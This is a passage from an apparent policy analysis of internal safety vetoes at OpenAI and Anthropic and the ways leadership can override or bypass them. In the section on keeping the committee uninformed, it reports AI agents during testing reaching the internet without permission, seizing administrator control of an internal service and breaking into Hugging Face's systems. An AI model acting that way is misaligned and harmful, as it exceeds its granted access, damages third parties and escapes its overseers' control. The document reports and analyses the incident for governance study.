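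The board and the Trust have to explicitly approve a Risk Report only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The marginal-risk argument is that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already create much the same danger. An extra check makes sense here because the argument is tempting to a company racing its competitors, and it could justify almost any release if every developer used it.

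The requirement also gives leadership a reason to call the risk low. A chief executive who does so needs only the officer's approval, but one who argues that the risk is high and competitors' models are just as dangerous needs the approval of the board and the Trust. Understating the risk would break the spirit of the policy, because Anthropic has promised to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small, but somebody would have to show that the risk had been understated.

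GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version, describes the trigger for involving the board and the Trust as a decision based partly on marginal risk. In the July text, partial reliance on marginal risk requires Anthropic to publish more of its reasoning, but the board and the Trust become involved only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. The officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so a member of staff may end up deciding what counts as a major role, and therefore whether the board gets a vote.

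The timing of the reports creates another gap. The rule on board and Trust approval applies to Risk Reports, which Anthropic does not publish with every new model. For a launch between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis if it determines that the new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy does not repeat the approval requirement for this analysis. Leadership could plausibly launch a model in the second month of a cycle and bring the marginal-risk argument to the board in the fifth.

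The policy makes some kinds of override harder to hide. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final Risk Report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. If a report concerns the officer, the people who can receive it must include a board member. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were wise. Leadership can't change the policy alone, because changes need the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. Still, Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, and nothing in it entitles an outsider to go to court.

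| Question | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the holder? | Presumably the nonprofit's board, nearly all of whose members also sat on the corporation's board in September 2026 | The policy has no rule; the officer is a member of staff |
| What triggers a review? | Actions relating to safety and security, a term OpenAI has not publicly defined | Risk Reports every three to six months, and "relevant" development and deployment decisions |
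| What if the holder is silent? | The release probably waits | The release waits, if both signatures are necessary |
| Who supplies the evidence? | Company leadership and the safety teams | In-house experts, with criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders |
| What staff does the holder have? | No known staff of its own | The officer oversees the resources for carrying out the policy |
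| Who outside can enforce the right? | California, through the courts | Nobody, under the policy itself |

The two companies have nearly opposite weaknesses. Anthropic's officer works among the people who run the tests and should hear of a problem early, but may depend on the chief executive for the job. OpenAI's committee is harder to dismiss and has the backing of a state government, but it could approve a dangerous model because nobody told it about the danger. Anthropic's veto would improve most if only the board or the Trust could remove the officer. OpenAI would gain more from giving its committee a few analysts.

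### The known uses of OpenAI's veto

The best evidence that OpenAI's committee has used its power comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. In May 2026 Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review. He testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, counts this as encouraging, despite its criticisms of OpenAI.

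The delays caused by questions may be the most informative part of the testimony. If leadership could release a model without waiting for the final review, a request for more data would not delay it. The testimony therefore suggests that, in practice, leadership waits for the committee's decision before releasing a model. It also suggests that the committee can slow a release without proving that the model is dangerous, which suits part-time directors because they need only notice that an answer is incomplete.

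The two formal requests are limited evidence that the committee can stop a release. Kolter described them as requests, and leadership apparently granted them, as it would have if the committee had been purely advisory and had good arguments. A right of approval is really tested when leadership wants to refuse the committee's request, and Kolter's testimony describes no case of this. The length of the delays also matters, since leadership might accept a one-week delay without complaint but fight a three-month one.

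Two cases are also very few. If leadership would resist three requests in ten, the chance of seeing no resistance in two independent requests would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. If it would resist half of them, the chance would still be 25 per cent. It would take 29 requests in a row without resistance to make a resistance rate of one in ten or higher an unlikely explanation, since such a rate would produce that run less than 5 per cent of the time. Real requests also aren't independent, because a committee can avoid asking for delays that it expects leadership to oppose.

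The testimony also came before the committee's hardest known decision, which was to clear GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI rated that model Critical for cybersecurity, the company's Preparedness Framework still had no written safeguards for the Critical tier, as Not For Private Gain points out. OpenAI had planned to update the framework before any model reached that tier. Without a written standard, a reviewer has to judge both the safeguards and how strong they should be, which makes it easier for a confident leadership to get its way.

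The clearance is evidence that Astra reached the committee, so leadership did not bypass the veto altogether. It does not indicate what the committee would have done with a worse model, or whether the committee approved Astra as leadership first proposed it or only after changes.

A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI chose in September 2026 not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee may have refused. Leadership may have expected it to refuse and withdrawn the model first, in which case the veto worked but left no evidence. Or leadership may have reached a decision it would have made even without a committee.

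The same difficulty arises at Anthropic. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause may cost the company a great deal, so it is good evidence that leadership sometimes puts safety ahead of sales. But it doesn't show whether the Responsible Scaling Officer could stop a release against Amodei's wishes, because Amodei stopped these releases himself.

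OpenAI could clear up much of the uncertainty about its committee without revealing anything dangerous. The corporation has to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to include when and how the committee used its authority. For each delay, it would be useful to know how long it lasted, what changed before release and whether leadership had argued against it. One two-month delay that leadership had opposed would be better evidence of a working veto than a dozen short delays it had accepted willingly.

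## How leadership gets round an internal veto without refusing it openly

Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee met no pushback, but his testimony can cover only the decisions that reached the committee. Leadership can avoid a refusal by letting a business partner release the model, declaring that no review is needed, changing the rule, keeping the committee uninformed, or removing the people who would object.

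Some of these acts are legitimate, since a company may revise its own rules and sometimes has good reason to dismiss someone. To prove a bypass, an investigator must show that the rule in force at the time required a review and that the release went ahead without one. Proving that leadership meant to avoid the review is a separate and harder task, because much of the evidence about intentions comes from people who have fallen out with the company. A rule change is easier to defend if the people entitled to make it did so publicly, with reasons, and before any particular release depended on it.

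### Letting a partner release the model

A partner that already has access to a model can make it available to users without asking the developer's internal officer, as Microsoft did with GPT-4.

Microsoft and OpenAI established the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to Microsoft, the two companies defined capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a partner's product. Microsoft bypassed the board in 2022 by testing GPT-4 in India, in a new version of its Bing search engine, before the board had approved the model. According to a letter to Altman from Senator Warren's office (2024), which relies on New York Times reporting, Microsoft first denied the test, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists pressed the company.

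It is less clear that OpenAI's leadership wanted the GPT-4 test in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation that found OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. If so, some people at OpenAI knew of the plan beforehand. The users in India did not know which model they were using. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Altman failed to mention the test to OpenAI's directors, who learned of it from somebody else.

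Microsoft has also written that it used the review process on several frontier models, including GPT-4. A completed review doesn't rule out a bypass, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 between the Indian test and the wider launch. An investigator needs to compare the approval date with the date someone outside the two companies first used the model.

In this case the second date was visible early. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found complaints about the chatbot from the November 2022 test, months before Microsoft announced the product. Microsoft did not disclose the test at first, as Semafor also noted. Users' complaints could show only that the test had happened. An insider had to reveal that the safety board hadn't approved it, so a bypass through a partner can stay hidden even when thousands of people have used the model.

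It would have helped if Microsoft had been unable to run the model until the board approved it. A broader rule probably would not have helped, since by Microsoft's description the rule already covered downstream use. OpenAI's current committee has the right to approve the corporation's actions, so it could require approval before a partner gets access, without waiting for the partner's launch. Warren's office asked OpenAI for a detailed account of every case in which its products had bypassed safety protocols. A regulator could usefully ask for the same account every year, with dates.

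### Declaring that no review is needed

If a senior manager says the lawyers have exempted a model from review, the review may never start, because few engineers will argue with a legal opinion.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described such an attempt in a sworn video deposition that the court heard in May 2026 during *Musk v. Altman*. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). She then made sure the model went through the board anyway, according to AI Directory, a website that summarised the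 testimony.

Murati has reasons to be critical of Altman. She said that he had undermined her in her job, and she now runs a competing company. But she was testifying under penalty of perjury, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that in 2023 she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the board to justify his removal more fully. The mismatch she found doesn't prove that Altman lied, since he could have misunderstood Kwon.

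Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati and others when they attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. That is relevant to why Musk sued, but not to what Altman told Murati about the exemption.

Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, as Piedmont Exedra reports. If that is the model Murati meant, his account conflicts with hers on whether the review took place. Hers deserves more weight because she was a witness describing her own actions, whereas Molo was asking an expert witness to accept an assumption. By her account, the attempt to bypass the review failed.

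David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right. If the model is safe, its users are lucky, but managers still learn that they can skip the review by claiming an exemption, and the next model may not be safe.

Murati stopped the attempt by asking the supposed source of the exemption, which probably took one conversation. A company shouldn't have to depend on an executive thinking to ask. It could require the general counsel to sign every exemption and send the internal officer a copy before release. An observer could then look for a release for which the company can produce neither a review nor a signed exemption. In the worked example above, a bypass stopped being worthwhile once its chance of discovery passed about 0.52. This rule could plausibly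 raise the chance well beyond that, because a missing document is easy to notice.

### Changing the rule

Leadership can change a rule once instead of having to bypass the veto successfully at every release. Suppose that each bypass has an expected cost of $150 million, as in the worked example, and that weakening the rule in public would cost $400 million in lost trust. Over three or more releases, changing the rule is cheaper. Leadership that plans many launches may therefore prefer a visible revision to a hidden bypass. Leadership that sincerely thinks the old rule was a mistake may also prefer to revise it openly, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which motive is behind the change.

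In May 2026, OpenAI added a weaker set of rules alongside a stronger one when it published the Frontier Governance Framework and kept its Preparedness Framework in effect. Not For Private Gain compared the two and called the newer document a watered-down version of the older one.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reaches a Critical capability | OpenAI will stop further development | No such commitment |
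| Outside evaluators | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges threats, thresholds and safeguards | Does not have this responsibility |
| Models in staff use | Included | Mostly excluded |

OpenAI wrote the newer framework to meet Californian and European law, and California can penalise the company for breaking it. The differences may therefore have an innocent explanation, since a company that faces penalties for breaking a promise will want to promise only what the law requires, and it can keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document. But this leaves the promises most useful to an internal officer with the weakest legal backing. If leadership kept developing a model that had reached a Critical capability, the officer could cite the Preparedness Framework, but California's penalties apply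 to the newer framework, which omits the relevant promise.

The critics conclude that OpenAI's commitment to the missing promises is in serious doubt. The company's conduct in 2026 gives some support to both sides. When Astra approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused some of its training and evaluation, which is consistent with still taking the older framework seriously. On 18 August it announced that it would adopt new safeguards, update the framework and slow training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run ten days later, and by the time the critics wrote in September, it had rated Astra Critical without publishing the update. Whether the restart broke the promise to stop development depends on which model the run was training and what safeguards OpenAI thought sufficient. The old framework listed no safeguards for the Critical tier, so it can't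 be used to judge whether they were sufficient.

A rule can also weaken because nobody revises it. OpenAI had promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but the text was 17 months old in September 2026 and still didn't mention the committee's power to stop a release. An officer who relied on it would have been citing an outdated description of the company.

Anthropic made a more direct change. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the protections required at each level of capability and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if they weren't ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, dropped that commitment. It also turned some of the company's promises into recommendations for the whole industry, including a security standard meant to stop governments from stealing a model.

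According to GovAI, Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". It also argues that detailed requirements for much more capable models were too rigid. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the highest standard of security isn't yet achievable.

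Anthropic's other reason for dropping the rule was that it gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Under the old policy, such a declaration could trigger expensive protections or even a pause. The same incentive leads people to claim false exemptions from burdensome rules, and here a developer acknowledged it in its own rules. Dropping the rule removes the incentive, along with whatever protection the rule gave.

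Anthropic kept its existing protections and the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. It added the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. But it dropped a promise that, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It replaced that threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

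These changes matter to the officer even though their formal power stayed the same. Under the old policy, an officer could point to a missing protection and remind the chief executive that the company had publicly promised to pause without it. Under the new one, the company can conclude in a Risk Report that the risk is unacceptably high and still defend the release, so the officer has to win an argument about judgement against someone who may badly want the release.

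The old promise was weaker than many people thought, because since its second version the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI was rather negative about the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably, particularly because the Risk Reports and the list of safety goals make the company more open, though both rely largely on its own reporting. GovAI also judged an honest weak promise better than a strong one the company wouldn't keep. It still thought that dropping the commitment made unsafe releases more likely, though it had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Anthropic announced a pause in general releases in November 2026, although the old commitment no longer bound it, and this counts against that doubt.

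Neither company's revision is a proven bypass. Both published their new texts, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length. An observer looking for a less honest revision should check its timing, because a threshold that moves a few weeks before a model would have crossed it deserves more suspicion than one that moves when no such model is close. This check requires dated copies of each policy and the test results of the models that followed. The observer should also look for promises that have moved from a document with legal penalties to one without them, and for places where "will" has become "may".

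When one company revises its framework, it can weaken vetoes at others. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, many of them modelled on it, and GovAI worries that they will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to lower their own commitments without adding anything in return. An officer at one of those companies can no longer cite Anthropic's promise to pause when arguing against a release.

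### Leaving the committee uninformed

OpenAI's board had trouble getting reliable information about releases before the present committee existed. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis has close ties to Musk, so her evidence may not be neutral, but she had served on the board she was describing.

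The false report about the enhancements was the easier failure to catch, because directors could check it against the safety board's decisions. When management says nothing, they have no statement to check.

The events before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raise the same problem for the Safety and Security Committee. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several warnings:

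- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made changes and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.
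- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI identified the connection on 20 July and disclosed the incident the next day.

OpenAI's account of the committee's work begins after the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on the new controls. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee played any part in the earlier decisions or had heard about the earlier failures to contain the models. It has asked OpenAI to disclose how the company kept the committee informed as staff discovered each incident.

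The evidence about what managers knew is better but mixed. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. On this account, the committee may have heard nothing because nobody senior had grasped the problem. But Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to be released on time.

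If that report is accurate, executives had received a general warning about the weakness that let the events of May and June continue, though the report doesn't show that they knew about the events themselves. It would have been natural to pass the warning on to the committee responsible for safety. It is not publicly known whether they did, so the evidence doesn't prove that they bypassed the committee.

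Even a well-informed committee might not have stopped the attack. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a veto over releases gave the committee no obvious occasion to act. The committee might also have heard about the service failure and agreed to let testing resume. But the first break-in at Hugging Face came six days after the discovery of 5 July. A rule requiring staff to tell the committee before restarting an evaluation after a serious breach would have given it a chance to ask questions in that time.

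OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who decides whether to stop a run or restore a system. It has also extended its monitoring to all internal model use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). More monitoring will give staff more problems to report, but the committee will benefit only if the rules require somebody to report the serious ones to it.

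The most useful measure is the delay between staff first recording a problem and the committee hearing of it. The internal team saw the problem 56 days before the public disclosure. If the committee didn't hear of it until July either, it was hardly better informed than the public. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the date on which it told the committee. An occasional long delay might be an honest mistake, but if the committee regularly heard about problems only after launch, someone probably chose the timing.

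### Removing the people who object

Leadership can also leave a veto intact and change who holds it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him then lost or gave up their seats, according to the letter from Warren's office. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at the company, testified that she worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". The case shows that people who hold a formal power can lose their positions soon after using it. However, the old board had used its power against a chief executive rather than a release, so the case doesn't show what would happen to an officer who vetoed a model.

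Leadership can leave a veto in place but weaken it by removing the staff who supply its holder with evidence. Campbell testified that at the end of 2024 she learned OpenAI would dissolve her AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. The company let members look for other jobs there, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work, so she left. Companies reorganise for many reasons, and neither closure proves that leadership was trying to get round a veto, but a committee that had relied on the teams' analysis would still have lost it.

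OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in the autumn of 2026 is more contested. None of the three sat on the Safety and Security Committee, but two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, which was examining the incident from outside. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Korbak said the company told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Jasmine Wang said the reason she heard for her dismissal was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and which she had asked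 it to remove.

Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified without the company's records. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't publish, and the former employees have an obvious interest in denying misconduct. The former employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, but the company was still working with METR in November, when it included METR in its pilot of on-site assessments. Even so, the dismissals may make employees who deal with outside evaluators more cautious about what they pass on.

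An observer should be most suspicious when a company removes a reviewer soon after an objection, gives no written reason, and lets leadership choose the successor. Timing alone is weak evidence, because someone who often objects may also have other disputes with management. Such suspicions would be easier to test if the committee, rather than leadership, had to approve the dismissal of anyone who reviews releases, because the committee would then see the reasons even if the public could not.

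Exit terms can also hide a dispute over a release. OpenAI's contracts once threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they ever criticised the company. In May 2024 it announced that it would stop using and enforcing those clauses. An officer bound by one could lose a dispute over a release and leave without being able to tell anyone why, and outsiders would take it for an ordinary change of job. Anyone investigating a departure should therefore ask what the officer signed when leaving.

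## What resignations and lost legitimacy cost after an open override

An open override invites a public fight that a bypass would let leadership avoid, because people know that somebody objected and that leadership went ahead anyway. Staff may resign, and those who stay, along with regulators and customers, may stop accepting leadership's right to decide. The worked example's figure of $500 million for the harm from an open override was invented. Real cases range from almost no harm to the near-collapse of a company, and in the most damaging one the staff punished the board that was trying to check leadership.

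### How OpenAI's staff reversed a decision of its board

OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Altman, on 17 November 2023. Its statement accused him of not being consistently candid with directors but gave no examples. Three days later, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. About 500 of roughly 770 staff signed at first, and the count soon passed 700. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) recounts.

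The threat was credible because the signatories would have lost so little by leaving. Microsoft had just hired Altman to lead a new research group, and its chief technology officer publicly promised OpenAI's staff jobs at matching pay. The prospect of lost pay is usually a large part of what makes a threat to resign hard to believe, and this offer removed most of that loss. Staying also carried a financial risk, because OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

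The number of signatories mattered just as much, because a board can replace ten researchers but can't quickly replace nine in ten employees. OpenAI could hardly have carried on without its staff, since much of its value lay in their ability to build the next model. The staff could have carried on at Microsoft, which already ran OpenAI's models on its own computers and had broad rights to the technology.

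Even directors who didn't care about the share price had a reason to give way. According to the staff letter, the board had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft together, they would have worked on the same technology there, and the directors would have lost both the company and their authority over the research.

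Some of the 700 people who signed the letter supporting Altman's return had money at stake, and others may have signed because their colleagues did, so the signatures don't prove that all of them thought the board was wrong. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter after voting to remove Altman.

No release was at stake either. OpenAI's summary of an outside law firm's review, published in March 2024, attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust and ruled out product safety concerns as a cause. But former directors testified in *Musk v. Altman* that their reasons included his resistance to board oversight, so the dispute was partly about whether anybody could check him, and the staff's response meant, in effect, that this board could not.

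Employees might side with leadership after an override instead of punishing it. Hundreds of them may have spent a year building the product the committee blocked, and its success would raise the value of their shares. A two-week delay probably wouldn't cause a revolt against the committee, but an indefinite block shortly before the company sold shares to the public might, even without leadership organising it.

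The board might have kept more support if it had explained itself. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, yet employees received little more than a short statement. Most of the fuller account came out later, in interviews and in court. An internal officer who vetoes a model could make the same mistake, especially if the evidence is too dangerous to publish. It would help if the officer wrote an explanation for the whole staff before refusing.

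### Safety resignations at OpenAI in 2024

Employees who resign over safety usually leave alone or in small groups, and they seldom name a release that leadership forced through. In April 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left his governance job at OpenAI because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had much more to do.

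Leike objected to how OpenAI set its priorities. He left within days of GPT-4o's launch, but he did not claim that leadership had launched it over his refusal, and the company did not withdraw it.

Kokotajlo's departure had more specific effects, though not on a release. He risked his vested shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and the company dropped its non-disparagement clauses after journalists reported on them. After leaving, he also told reporters about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. The test had happened about a year and a half earlier, so his account could not stop it. It could still affect later decisions, because a manager who remembers the case should expect a higher chance of discovery the next time someone suggests a bypass.

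### Jacob Coxon and Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

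Coxon was not responding to an override. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He had worked there for only four months, which limits what he could have seen. He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes his sincerity easier to believe, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

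Anthropic made no immediate comment, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was "correct" about the danger. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and conceded that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic was "trying its best" and that the risk from current models was low.

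An employer that mostly agrees with its critic is harder to embarrass. If Anthropic had denied the danger, journalists could have looked for documents that contradicted the denial. But Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, and no document could settle their disagreement about whether to continue the work.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes him as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei's essay attributes his change of mind to two developments other than the resignation: AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

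Coxon also cited that summer's security incidents as evidence of the danger. The same incidents may have influenced both men, so Amodei might have written much the same essay even if Coxon had stayed. The resignation could have affected when Amodei published it or how strongly he worded it, but there is no public evidence that it did.

The same caution applies to the pause in general releases that Anthropic announced on 30 November, 12 weeks after Coxon left. To credit the pause to Coxon's resignation, an investigator would need something like an internal plan from early September to go ahead with a launch, and a later message citing the resignation as a reason to stop it.

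### David Robinson and OpenAI

David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He announced his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 and argued that AI companies needed the kind of rigour expected of nuclear plants.

Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. The company releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes a passage from TechCrunch in which Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*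 (2026) reports that he cited the company's failure to stop its models from going rogue in testing, but also described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices.

In the published accounts, he never names a model that leadership released over a safety officer's refusal. If his description is right, there may have been few refusals to override, because staff who expect to fix a known weakness after launch have less reason to object beforehand. A company can therefore never override a refusal and still release models that it should have held back.

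OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. It had decided in September, before the essay appeared, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so the essay can't have prompted that decision. There is no public evidence that the essay changed a later release, though a company might not announce a change such as two extra weeks of testing.

### Bengio's call to leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) took the argument further and urged safety-minded researchers to resign. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He mentioned Coxon's account of colleagues who expected the race to continue whatever they did and had settled for making their own work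 as safe as they could.

Like Coxon, Bengio was not responding to an override. Anthropic paused its general releases about seven weeks after his appeal, but nothing public shows that the appeal caused the pause or changed any other release. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI intended to be safe by design and wants to recruit the people he was addressing. His interest is no reason to dismiss his argument, but the recruiting meant that his readers had a job to go to, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

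In their 2023 letter, OpenAI's employees said what the board had to do to keep them, and the board did it. Bengio instead asked people to leave whatever the companies did next. Leadership gains nothing by delaying a launch to please a researcher who will resign anyway. Coxon and Robinson likewise announced decisions they had already made. Their resignations may have informed the public, but leadership could not have won them back by changing a particular release.

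### How rarely officials and directors leave in protest

AI companies are young, and a few famous departures are weak evidence of how people usually behave. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior officials who left the US government between 1900 and 1970. Fewer than one in ten protested publicly when they resigned. The rest left quietly, including some who seriously disagreed with the president they served.

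Weisband and Franck found that public protest was more common among British ministers than American officials, and they attributed much of the difference to what happened after a resignation. A British minister who resigned kept a seat in Parliament, could defend the decision there, and often returned to office. An American official lost their public platform along with the job and was unlikely to get another senior post. Whether officials protest publicly therefore depends partly on their career prospects, so a quiet departure is poor evidence that the official had no objection.

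AI researchers are in some ways closer to the British ministers. Their skills are scarce, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. But a researcher who objects to the race as a whole can't escape it by joining a competitor. Coxon left the industry. That is a much greater sacrifice than changing employers, which is presumably why few people do it.

Resignations by company directors offer some evidence of the financial cost. Since 2004, US listed companies have had to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, and to publish any letter the director writes about it. Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen studied these disputes in *Boardroom Brawls* (2017) and found that share prices tended to fall when the disputes became public.

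When a company's share price falls after a director leaves, investors may be reacting to the news that the company is in trouble rather than to the loss of the director. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz, found that companies whose independent directors left unexpectedly went on to have worse results, more restated accounts and more lawsuits alleging fraud. One explanation is that the directors saw the trouble coming and left to protect their reputations. A departure may therefore be a valuable warning even if it does no damage itself.

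The disclosure rule would be useful at a publicly listed AI developer, but it might not cover the most important person. It applies to directors of the listed company, and Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board. If OpenAI's corporation went public and he resigned because leadership had overridden his committee, the rule would probably not require the corporation to say so.

### An open override with the dissent in print

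When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved eteplirsen in September 2016, it overrode its own reviewers and published their objections. The drug treats some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. It is meant to help them produce dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, relied heavily on a trial of only 12 boys. In a later study, dystrophin levels rose from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of normal after 48 weeks, and the reviewers doubted that such a small rise would help anyone.

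An outside advisory committee voted seven to six against the case for accelerated approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve the drug anyway. Ellis Unger, a senior official in the review, appealed against her decision and called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo". A panel under the agency's acting chief scientist examined the dispute and criticised the case for approval. Robert Califf, the commissioner, deferred to Woodcock, and the agency released the memoranda along with the approval.

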